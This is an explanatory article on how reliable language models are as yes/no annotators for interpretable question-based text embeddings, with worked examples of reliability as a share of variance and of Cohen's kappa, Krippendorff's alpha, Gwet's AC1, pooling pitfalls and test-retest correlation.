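# How reliable are language models as annotators of concepts?

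## Language models as raters that answer questions about concepts

Annotation means labelling material, such as texts or images, so that someone can analyse it. For example, a political scientist who wants to know how often newspapers discuss immigration needs someone to read the articles and mark the relevant ones. Until recently, people did most of this work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of it. A researcher gives the model a passage and a question, and the model answers yes or no.

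Some researchers treat the answers as measurements. They put a fixed list of questions (a *question set*) to a model about every text and record 1 for yes and 0 for no. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this by asking whether the text "Apple is a technology company" is about AI, about sports and about food, which gives the row [1, 0, 0]. Over a whole collection, each question yields a column of ones and zeros, called here a *question-answer feature*. An ordinary text embedding also turns a text into a row of numbers, but nobody can tell by looking what a given number stands for. You can tell what a question-answer feature stands for by reading its question, provided that the model's answers follow the question. If the answers would change when the model is asked again on another day or when the question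 is rephrased, the column is a poor guide to which texts have the property it is named for. Researchers who work with human raters have dealt with this problem for decades, and their statistics apply to models with few changes.

### From questions to brain maps

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind, called QA-Emb, and used it to predict brain activity. Three volunteers had each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks activity in about 100,000 small regions called voxels. The researchers used six prompts to have GPT-4 write 674 yes/no questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" Smaller models then answered the questions for each moment of each story. The *item*, or thing being annotated, was the ten words leading up to that moment.

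Next came a linear regression. Leaving aside some machinery for the delay in the fMRI signal, the predicted response of voxel $v$ at time $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_q w_{vq}\, a_q(t),$$

where $a_q(t)$ is the answer to question $q$ and $w_{vq}$ is a weight that the regression learns from the recordings. Benara and colleagues then used elastic net, a form of regression that drops features it can do without, to cut the 674 questions to 29. The short version reached a mean correlation of 0.122 with recordings it had not seen, against 0.118 for an older readable model with 985 word-based features.

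People interpreting such a model look mostly at its weights. The question about "a physical environment or setting" had high weights in areas already associated with places, including the occipital place area. The weights for "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" resembled the known language network. The weights for physical action were strongly skewed toward the right hemisphere, which had little precedent, and Benara and colleagues offered this as a possible new insight. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, a follow-up that cut 606 candidate questions to 35, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) state that if a theory explains a voxel's responses, the weight for the matching question will be high there. The project's web page, Microsoft's *automated brain explanations*, also presents the weights as maps of language selectivity. Each such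 reading is an *interpretive claim*, a statement that the concept named by a question explains, or is represented in, the thing under study.

Good prediction does not establish such a claim. A reviewer of the 35-question model, writing in *Open reviews* (2026), points out that one could rotate the feature space, replacing the 35 columns with 35 mixtures of them, and predict brain responses equally well with entirely different weights. The reviewer also asks what it could mean that visual areas have positive weights for questions about sensation and introspection when the volunteers were only listening. The weights get their meaning from the column names, so interpreting them depends heavily on whether the answers measure what the columns are named for.

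When Singh and colleagues speak of confirming "reliability", they mean that of their maps, not of the language model's answers. Their maps correlated at 0.17 on average with maps from the earlier literature, and at 0.30 between one volunteer and the other two. The comparison between volunteers cannot expose bad annotation because they heard largely the same stories, so the same answers, including any mistakes, went into every map. A better test of the names was a new experiment with stories in which each paragraph focused on one question's topic. In that experiment, the average correlation with the weights was 0.16 over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels.

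### What the researchers checked about the answers

Because wrong answers would undermine the explanations, Benara and colleagues averaged the answers from two models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, and two prompts. In one prompt, they asked for yes or no followed by an explanation. In the other, they first gave the model some worked examples. Averaging raised the mean correlation with brain activity slightly, from between 0.105 and 0.114 for the separate raters to 0.116. Both prompts contained the question in the same words, so the comparison tested the format of the prompt, not the wording of the question.

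Benara and colleagues also tested the models on 54 datasets with known yes/no labels. Accuracy was fairly high on average, but on "Is the input about math research?" it was close to the 50% that guessing would give, because the models also answered yes for most texts from other quantitative fields. The texts in these datasets averaged over 50 words, while the brain study used ten-word fragments, which Benara and colleagues consider easier. That is plausible for "Is the sentence a command?" but less plausible for questions that need context, such as whether a fragment expresses skepticism.

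To save money, Benara and colleagues trained a small model to imitate LLaMA-3's answers to all 674 questions at once. On the two test stories, its answers matched LLaMA-3's 88.5% of the time. Yet the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, which they attribute to each prediction drawing on many questions and many fragments. Predictive success is therefore weak evidence that the answers to any single question are correct.

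None of these checks is a repeatability statistic. Benara and colleagues report no correlation between two runs of the same model, no rate of agreement between their two models or two prompts, and neither of the standard chance-corrected coefficients, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. They averaged the two models' answers, so they already had the data to count how often the models differed.

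The final 29 questions include an accidental repetition: "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?" Their importance is almost identical (0.547 and 0.545 of the top question's). This may mean that the model answered them alike, because elastic net tends to share weight among correlated columns. Only the correlation between the two columns would confirm it.

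Later question-based embeddings mostly take their answers from a second model trained on a language model's answers. Sun and colleagues estimated that putting 10,000 questions to GPT-4o-mini about 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551. They instead collected its answers for about 1,000 articles per question and trained a classifier to imitate them, for a total of about $41. The classifier matched GPT-4o-mini's answers 96% of the time. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, train a regression for each question on model answers to just 100 texts. The regression outputs a probability of yes, which a threshold converts to 1 or 0. Performance on their tasks peaked at a threshold of about 0.3, so a text can be marked 1 even when the regression gives yes a probability below 0.5. They warn that too low a threshold may mark as yes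 what a human would call no. Singh and colleagues used answers directly from an ensemble of language models.

A classifier trained on a language model's answers gives the same results every time it runs because its weights are fixed. Those results still depend on the answers the language model happened to give on the day of training.

### The answer table

It helps to picture all the answers as a table with three dimensions: items, questions and raters. A *rater* is whatever gives an answer, either a person or a model with a given prompt and settings. For one question, the table might look like this (the fragments and answers are invented):

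| Fragment | Model A, "mention", run 1 | Model A, "mention", run 2 | Model A, "reference" | Model B, "mention" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we drove all night to get to Memphis before the | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| she never said a word to me about the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and I was standing there in the doorway just laughing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| he went back to where he had always been happy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
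| they had put him in the hospital for three weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An annotation can be repeated with a new run, a new wording or a different model. A *run* is one pass of the same model over the same items with the same prompt and settings. In the table, the answer about the doorway changes on a second run. A *wording* is one of several phrasings meant to ask the same thing, but the answer can depend on which one is used, since "where he had always been happy" arguably references a place without mentioning one. A different model may also apply the concept differently. Model B, for example, does not count an unnamed hospital as a specific place. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions for business texts in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, calling them within-configuration, cross-prompt and cross-model reliability.

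Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, writes the idea as an equation in which each answer is the sum of an overall average, contributions from the item, the prompt, the model and its temperature setting (which controls randomness), terms for their combinations, and noise between repeated calls. The combinations matter a great deal for features because they can change which texts get a 1, as when a model gives odd answers about hospitals. A model that answers yes slightly too often everywhere shifts the whole column but leaves the differences between texts mostly intact. Messing also requires all the prompt variants to measure the same thing. If "mention" and "reference" differ in meaning, an answer that changes when one word replaces the other is not an error.

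A model's consistency across repeated rounds of annotation does not guarantee that it will agree with other models. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) compared five models over repeated rounds and found that agreement between models was consistently weaker than each model's own repeatability.

### Reliability as a share of variance

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and mental tests, splits every observed answer into a stable part and an error:

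$$X_{ir} = T_i + E_{ir}.$$

Here $X_{ir}$ is the answer about item $i$ on repetition $r$. The stable part $T_i$, traditionally the "true score", is the average answer over endlessly many repetitions, and $E_{ir}$ is whatever remains. For a yes/no question, $T_i$ is simply the probability that the model says yes to item $i$. If the errors are unrelated to the stable parts, the variances add up, and reliability is the stable share:

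$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}.$$

Suppose a model answers yes 90% of the time when a passage mentions a place and 5% of the time when it does not, and that 20 of 100 passages mention one. The average answer is 0.22, so the total variance is 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The stable variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.05)² = 0.116. Reliability is 0.116 / 0.172, or about 0.67, which is also roughly the correlation to expect between two runs.

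If the same model rates 100 passages of which only 2 mention a place, its behaviour on each kind of passage is unchanged, but the stable variance falls to 0.014, the total to 0.063, and reliability to 0.23. Reliability therefore depends on both the rater and the collection of items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same thing with a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the entries on a checklist rank a set of responses. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-entry checklists, its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.52, the same as the error-free answer key. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

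The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a repetition, and what counts as error depends on that choice. Model A's habit of counting hospitals is part of the stable score if only the run varies, but it becomes error if the model varies too. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers repeated to interpret a reliability of 0.8 for a feature.

### Accuracy, validity and agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that match a set of correct labels. In the example above, accuracy is 94% for the collection with 20 place passages and 95% for the one with 2, while reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.23. Reliability can also be high when accuracy is low. A model that counts every text with equations as math research may give the same answers every time on a mixture of mathematics, chemistry and history, and still mislabel all the chemistry texts.

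Answers are *valid* if they measure the concept that the question names. Matching human labels does not always establish this. When Singh and colleagues compared their map for *time* with earlier studies, they noted that the studies filed under that keyword may concern the timing of tasks rather than mentions of time. A model could match human labels for "Does the input mention time?" perfectly, and its answers would still be the wrong evidence for a claim about how the brain tracks intervals. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, also warn against taking agreement between raters as evidence of validity, since annotators may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

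*Raw agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, can be high even when the raters are unreliable. If two raters ignore the texts and each say yes at random 5% of the time, they will agree on an average of 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, though the expected correlation between their answers is zero. Raw agreement depends on the *base rate*, the share of items for which the answer is yes. This makes the 88.5% match of Benara and colleagues' cheap model hard to interpret, because if most of the 674 questions rarely apply to a ten-word fragment, a model that always said no might do about as well. The 96% reported by Sun and colleagues is hard to interpret for the same reason, since they designed their questions to get a yes for one narrow group of texts and a no for everything else.

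### Raters and respondents

Researchers also give language models personality inventories and political surveys and compute some of the same coefficients on the results, but the model has a different role there. Zhu describes testing as involving an examinee, a test and a scorer. A model that rates its agreement with "I enjoy large parties" is the examinee, whereas a model that annotates passages is the scorer, with each passage in the examinee's position.

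If a model tends to answer yes, a researcher who wants to know which passages describe a party has to correct for that tendency, but for a researcher studying how agreeable the model is, the tendency is a result. A model with a consistent personality profile may still sort passages inconsistently. Camuffo and colleagues compare the annotating model to a trained coder with a codebook, who applies the researcher's criteria and is not asked for opinions.

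## Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for yes/no answers

To check a trained coder, researchers usually have a second coder answer the same questions about the same items and compare the results. The same check works for a model. Suppose a model answers "Does the text mention a place?" about 100 texts, and a second rater then does the same. The second rater can be a person, another model or just another run of the first model, since the arithmetic doesn't change. Here are the counts for two invented collections, one in which places are rare and one in which they are common:

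| Collection | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 6 | 3 | 3 | 88 |
| Balanced | 47 | 3 | 3 | 47 |

The raters disagree on six texts in each collection, so raw agreement is 0.94 in both. But in the rare collection, at least one rater said yes to only 12 texts, and the raters agree on six of them. In the balanced collection, at least one rater said yes to 53 texts, and they agree on 47. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both quantify this difference.

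### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). It compares the agreement that the raters reached, $A_o$, with the agreement they would have reached by chance, $A_e$. The most they could gain over chance is $1 - A_e$, and what they actually gained is $A_o - A_e$. Kappa is the second as a fraction of the first:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

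A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less.

To calculate $A_e$, you have to assume how raters would answer if they ignored the texts. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare three assumptions. The coefficient S assumes that raters would pick every category equally often, so for yes/no questions $A_e$ is always one half. Scott's pi assumes that both raters would say yes at the same rate, the average of their actual rates. Cohen's kappa assumes that each rater would say yes at their own actual rate. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two raters agree on 70% of 100 items and have somewhat different rates, which gives 0.40 for S, 0.341 for pi and 0.348 for kappa.

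If the raters say yes to shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the texts, Cohen's version of chance agreement is

$$A_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

In the rare collection each rater says yes to 9 texts, so $A_e$ is 0.09² + 0.91² = 0.836, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.63. In the balanced collection, $A_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88.

When two raters say yes equally often, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their answers, coded as ones and zeros. In the rare collection, the covariance is 0.06 − 0.09² = 0.0519 and the variance is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819, so the correlation is 0.0519 / 0.0819 = 0.63, the same value as kappa. If the two raters are runs of the same model, this correlation estimates the model's reliability, meaning the stable share of the variance in its answers.

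### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in communication research. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) pools all the answers, regardless of who gave them, to calculate alpha. $D_o$ is how often two answers about the same text differ. $D_e$ is how often two answers drawn at random from the pool would differ.

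With two raters and 100 texts, the pool holds $n = 200$ answers, of which $n_1$ are yes and $n_0$ are no. Let $d$ be the number of texts on which the raters disagree. Then $D_o$ is $d/100$, or $2d/n$. For $D_e$, draw one answer and then a second from the $n-1$ that remain, which gives $2 n_0 n_1 / (n(n-1))$. Dividing one by the other leaves

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,d}{n_0\, n_1}.$$

The rare collection has 18 yes answers and 182 no answers, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 6) / (182 × 18) = 0.64. In the balanced collection it is 1 − (199 × 6) / (100 × 100) = 0.88. Alpha is slightly higher than kappa (0.63) in the rare collection because the second answer is drawn from the remaining 199 answers instead of all 200. This difference disappears as the number of texts grows.

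Alpha also works for answers on a scale. When texts are rated from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5, so alpha multiplies each disagreement, in both $D_o$ and $D_e$, by a squared distance. For unordered categories, the distance is 1 whenever two answers differ. For interval scales it is the difference between the two numbers, and for ordinal scales it depends on how many answers lie between the two ranks. Krippendorff's example with four raters and twelve items gives an alpha of 0.743 if the data are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as an interval scale. A paper that reports alpha for ratings therefore has to state which distance it used. For yes/no answers the choice doesn't affect alpha, because there is only one possible distance between different answers and it cancels out.

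### Missing answers

A model sometimes refuses to answer, or returns something other than yes or no. Alpha can handle these gaps, as well as any number of raters. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives a version for two categories. In effect, it takes the share of answer pairs that differ for each text and averages these shares, giving more weight to texts with more answers. If text $u$ has $m_u$ answers and a share $s_u$ of its pairs differ, then

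$$D_o = \frac{\sum_u m_u s_u}{n},$$

while $D_e$ stays as before. A text with only one answer drops out, because there is nothing to compare it with.

For example, the five invented fragments about Memphis, the doorway, the hospital and so on have four answers each, and 9 of the 20 answers are yes. In three fragments, one answer differs from the other three, so 3 of the 6 pairs differ and each fragment adds 4 × 3/6 = 2 to the sum. The other two fragments are unanimous and add nothing. $D_o$ is 6/20 = 0.30, $D_e$ is 198/380 = 0.52, and alpha is 0.42.

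Suppose that Model A had refused to answer about the doorway on its first run, where it gave the only yes. That leaves 19 answers and raises alpha to 0.59, although the model is no more reliable. If models tend to refuse the harder texts, alpha will measure reliability only on the easier ones, so the number of missing answers should appear next to alpha.

### Correlation and agreement

Suppose one rater scores three texts 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, because adding a constant to every score leaves correlation unchanged. Alpha with the interval distance is 0, because scores for the same text are no closer together than scores picked at random. The squared difference between the two scores for a text is always 4, and the average squared difference between any two of the six scores is also 4.

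With yes/no answers, the nearest thing to a constant shift is one rater saying yes more readily than the other. Suppose the first rater says yes to 20 of 100 texts, and the second says yes to those 20 and to 40 more. The correlation is 0.41, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.17. Now suppose the 40 disagreements go both ways, so that both raters say yes to the same 20 texts and each says yes to 20 more that the other rejects. Alpha is still 0.17, but kappa is also 0.17, lower than when all the disagreement ran in one direction.

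In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) prefer alpha to kappa. One of their main reasons is that a systematic difference between raters is evidence of unreliability, so it should not raise the coefficient.

Whether the shift matters depends on how the answers will be used. In a regression that uses one rater's scores, adding a constant to every score changes only the intercept, so correlation is a reasonable guide. If the researcher wants to know how many texts mention a place, or if one model annotated half the collection and another model the rest, the shift is an error and alpha is the better choice.

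### When yes is rare

Kappa is 0.88 in the balanced collection and 0.63 in the rare one, even though the raters disagree equally often. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox in 1990, and people still call it the kappa paradox. Alpha behaves the same way. Anyone who checks a long question set will see this pattern, since many of the questions will apply to only a few texts.

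*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the online campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, contains a real version of the two collections. Two people labelled 1,482 posts with ten yes/no codes. Four of the codes show the range (the last column, AC1, is an alternative to kappa):

| Code | Yes rates of the two coders | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse tool perception | 33.0%, 32.7% | 91.8% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
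| Personal relevance | 9.6%, 4.3% | 91.4% | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Interpersonal substitution | 1.8%, 7.7% | 93.6% | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Over-reliance in decisions | 0.1%, 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers relied mainly on AC1, arguing that kappa and alpha are too low for very rare codes. This is reasonable for over-reliance, where one coder marked a single post and the other marked none, which is too little to judge by. The argument is weaker for personal relevance, where the published rates imply that one coder marked about 143 posts and the other about 64, with about 40 in common. The kappa of 0.35 is reasonable evidence that the two coders were applying this code differently. The study's frequency table describes 143 posts as marked by both coders, which is impossible if the second coder marked only 64.

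A case with models as raters looks similar. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, had language models annotate about 76,000 chatbot answers to questions such as who invented the radio. The label "erasure" was for answers that named a single inventor as settled fact and left out the rivals. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite agreed on 97.0% of answers, with a kappa of 0.60. Guey and colleagues attributed the modest kappa to the rarity of erasure "rather than disagreement". But the two figures imply that the models applied the label to about 3.9% of answers on average and both applied it to about 2.4%, so they agreed on fewer than half of the answers that at least one of them called erasure.

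*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) examines 7,763 cases in which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's model recommended a given brand, and compares the stage at which each model dropped it. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but chance alone would give 93.0%, so kappa is 0.29, which the paper calls "more honest" than the raw figure. Nearly all the matches were for brands that neither model had found in the first place. In the 450 cases where at least one model had found the brand, the stages matched 67 times, or 15%.

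### Gwet's AC1 and the argument over chance

The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks the problem is how kappa models chance agreement. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 and they disagree about the other seven, so agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd and proposes a different model of chance agreement.

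In Gwet's model, a rater is certain about some items, and right about them, and flips a fair coin for the rest. Chance agreement can occur only when at least one rater is flipping a coin, and then the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters flip coins, so Gwet estimates it from the average yes rate $\pi$. If raters did nothing but flip coins, $\pi$ would be one half. Gwet therefore uses $4\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 1 when $\pi$ is one half and 0 when all the answers are the same. Half of that is the chance agreement:

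$$\text{AC1} = \frac{A_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

In the balanced collection, AC1 is 0.88, the same as kappa. In the rare collection, $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.164 and AC1 is 0.93. So for the same raw agreement, AC1 rises as the concept gets rarer, whereas kappa falls. The rise in AC1 makes sense if the coin model is right, because frequent coin flipping would have produced far more than 9% yes answers.

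Unsure raters may favor one answer, whereas AC1 assumes they choose yes or no with equal probability. A model that can't tell whether a ten-word fragment expresses skepticism might answer no. For two raters who ignore the texts and say yes at random 5% of the time, kappa is 0 and AC1 is about 0.90.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain why this happens. For two unrelated raters with the same yes rate $\pi$, $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that they *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this quantity cannot exceed one half, even if some of the raters answer at random. In one of Vach and Gerke's examples, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They conclude that verbal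 labels for kappa values, such as "substantial", should not be used for AC1.

Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that chance agreement is always one half. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which tests models as judges, omits kappa because its data are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). For yes/no answers PABAK equals $2A_o - 1$, the same as S, so it contains no information beyond raw agreement. It is 0.88 in both invented collections and 0.81 for the two raters who ignore the texts.

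Gwet's argument that kappa falls as the trait gets rarer, even if a rater's error rates stay fixed, is better than the example of the 125 people. It is true, so kappa is a poor measure of a rater's skill. But reliability as a share of variance has the same property, which is why it fell from 0.67 to 0.23 in the earlier example when fewer passages mentioned a place. A question-answer feature covers one particular collection. If the concept is rare there, even a low rate of false yeses can account for most of the 1s in the column, and kappa should then be low.

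Gwet's own example supports this reading. One rater judged that two people lacked the trait, the other judged that five lacked it, and no person was in both groups. If the study was meant to find people without the trait, a coefficient near zero is accurate.

*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about kappa and alpha have been growing since 2013. Part of the disagreement is over what "reliability" means. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, says reliability coefficients show how far coders agree. Krippendorff asks whether the data can stand in for the things coded, so alpha is 0 when the coders could not tell those things apart. Krippendorff's question is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what a feature means.

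*Positive agreement* is a simpler statistic that makes the disagreement easier to see. It is twice the number of items both raters marked yes, divided by the total number of yeses they gave, and is roughly the chance that a second rater will confirm a yes. It is 12/18 = 0.67 in the rare collection and 94/100 = 0.94 in the balanced one. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators said yes to one criterion in 11.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. Those figures imply a positive agreement of about 0.48, so a second annotator confirms a yes less than half the time. A reader who saw only the AC1 would probably not guess this.

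Researchers also invoke the paradox where it doesn't apply. In *UrduSpeech*, ul Haq, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six people rate the quality of speech recordings and their labels on a five-point scale. Fleiss's kappa, a version of Scott's pi for several raters, was only 0.141. The researchers attribute this to the paradox because the raters were within one point of each other 87.67% of the time, but exact agreement averaged only 57%. Also, 92.78% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and two raters who ignored the recordings and gave 4s and 5s that often would be within one point of each other at least 86% of the time.

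### How much one answer can matter

When yes is rare, the coefficient depends heavily on a few answers. If one rater in the rare collection changes one shared yes to no, alpha drops from 0.64 to 0.55. The same change in the balanced collection lowers alpha from 0.88 to 0.86. In the extreme case, where both raters say yes only to the same one text out of 100, alpha is 1, but it falls to 0 if one of them changes that answer to no.

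Small samples have the same problem. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored 14 models on several attributes. On one attribute they agreed about 13 of the 14, and kappa was 0.00. On another they agreed about all 14, and the paper again gives 0.00. If both raters give every item the same score, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) leaves the entry blank in a case like this, which is better practice because a value of 0 suggests that the raters failed to tell the items apart, even though the items did not differ on that attribute.

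An interval around the coefficient shows how uncertain it is. No simple formula describes how alpha varies from sample to sample, so Hayes and Krippendorff use a bootstrap. They draw pairs of answers at random from the data, with replacement, until they have as many pairs as they started with. They compute alpha from these pairs, and repeat the drawing and computing 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Resampling whole texts is safer, because all the pairs of answers about one text share whatever is unusual about it.

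A standard large-sample formula for kappa gives a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.90 for the rare collection and about 0.79 to 0.97 for the balanced one. Both collections have 100 texts and six disagreements, but the interval for the rare collection is about three times as wide.

The interval narrows when more texts get a yes. At a base rate of 9%, a researcher who wants about 50 such texts needs around 550 in total. Adding texts because they obviously mention a place would take less work, but alpha would then describe the enriched sample. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random or nearly random sample of the collection the researcher wants to describe. If only one text in a collection of 100 gets a yes, about 37% of resamples will leave it out, and alpha is undefined for those resamples. The researcher can then say only that the reliability of that question is unknown.

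### Why pooling questions is a mistake

With dozens or hundreds of questions, it is tempting to put all the answers together and compute one kappa. This can make worthless answers look good. Suppose two raters answer two questions about 400 texts without reading any of them. They say yes at random 95% of the time to "Is the text in English?" and 5% of the time to "Does the text mention a volcano?" On average, the counts would be:

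| Question | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 361 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Volcano | 1 | 19 | 19 | 361 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Both pooled | 362 | 38 | 38 | 362 | 0.905 | 0.81 |

For each question, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which is also the raters' actual agreement, so kappa is 0. When the answers to both questions are pooled, half are yes and half are no, so chance agreement falls to 0.5 and kappa is (0.905 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.81. The pooled kappa is high because the raters know that English is common and volcanoes are rare, even though they have learned nothing about any text. Alpha gives the same result.

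Pooling probably affects some published figures. Guey and colleagues also had their two models record which inventors each chatbot answer named. The models agreed on 98.4% of about 190,000 decisions, with a kappa of 0.95, but these decisions cover many inventors with very different base rates. Wright, Bell, Newton and Marconi appear in 98% to 100% of the answers about their inventions, while Alexander Popov appears in about half of the answers about radio that were not in Russian. Spotting a name is easy, so the models may well be reliable for every inventor. We can't confirm that from the pooled kappa, because part of it comes from both models usually answering yes for Bell and no for some others.

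Pooling different kinds of text causes a similar problem. Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, had three language models classify the reasoning in 1,126 arguments, with three runs each. Alpha was 0.748 for mathematics, 0.582 for everyday arguments and 0.551 for legal ones, but 0.712 overall. The overall figure overstates agreement on the everyday and legal arguments.

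Averaging separate coefficients avoids the inflation but still hides how much they vary. In the GPT-4o study, kappa averaged about 0.51 over the ten codes but ranged from 0.00 to 0.82, so a claim about one code depends on that code's kappa. Krippendorff describes alpha as a statistic for one variable at a time, and each question in a set is a variable. For the 29 questions that Benara and colleagues used to interpret brain recordings, that would mean 29 alphas, each with an interval. Researchers can also publish the four counts for each question in one row of a table, so that readers can calculate kappa, alpha, AC1 or positive agreement.

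## Asking the same question twice: test-retest reliability

*Test-retest reliability* is the correlation between the answers from two runs of the same model. When psychologists give people the same test twice, the people may remember their first answers. A model's answers don't depend on earlier requests unless the prompt includes them, so a researcher can repeat a question as often as the budget allows.

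In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided twice which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review. The two runs kept similar numbers of records, 493 and 509, but disagreed about 94, so they agreed on 91.7%. The correlation between the runs, calculated from the published counts, is 0.83. This disagreement matters little for estimating how many records are relevant, but if the decisions are used as a variable in an analysis, about a sixth of that variable's variance is noise.

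### A probability for each item

Suppose that the model says yes to item $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that every run is an independent draw, as if each item had its own weighted coin. Two runs then correlate only because some items have a higher $p$ than others, so the covariance between the runs is $\operatorname{Var}(p)$. The answers in each run are ones and zeros with mean $\bar{p}$, so their variance is $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$. The correlation is therefore the stable share of the variance:

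$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}.$$

If half the items have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the mean is 0.5. Every item is 0.4 away from the mean, so $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is 0.16 and the correlation is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. Two runs agree when both label an item yes or both label it no, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

A quite different model would give the same two figures. Suppose it always gives the same answer on 64% of the items, half of them yes and half no, and picks yes or no with equal probability on the other 36%. Two runs again agree 82% of the time and correlate at 0.64. More runs would distinguish the two models. Over ten runs, all ten answers match for about 35% of items in the first case and 64% in the second. The difference affects how much repetition can help. A majority vote over three runs finds the likelier answer 97% of the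 time when that answer has a probability of 0.9, but when the probability is 0.5, the vote is still equally likely to go either way.

Researchers report repeatability in several ways, and the figures are easy to confuse. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, two runs differ on 18% of items, three runs all match on 73%, and 10% of answers differ from the item's more likely answer. Soares de Lima and colleagues report the three-run figure and found that each of their models gave the same label all three times for 81% to 89% of arguments.

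### Graded answers

For scores on a scale, the usual statistic is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between the average scores of different runs, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variance. This version is called ICC(2,1). Another version, ICC(3,1), omits the run term, so a constant shift between runs doesn't lower it. If a model scores three texts 2, 5 and 8 in one run and 3, 6 and 9 in the next, the item variance is 9 and the run variance is 0.5. ICC(2,1) is 9 / (9 + 0.5) = 0.95, while ICC(3,1) is 1.

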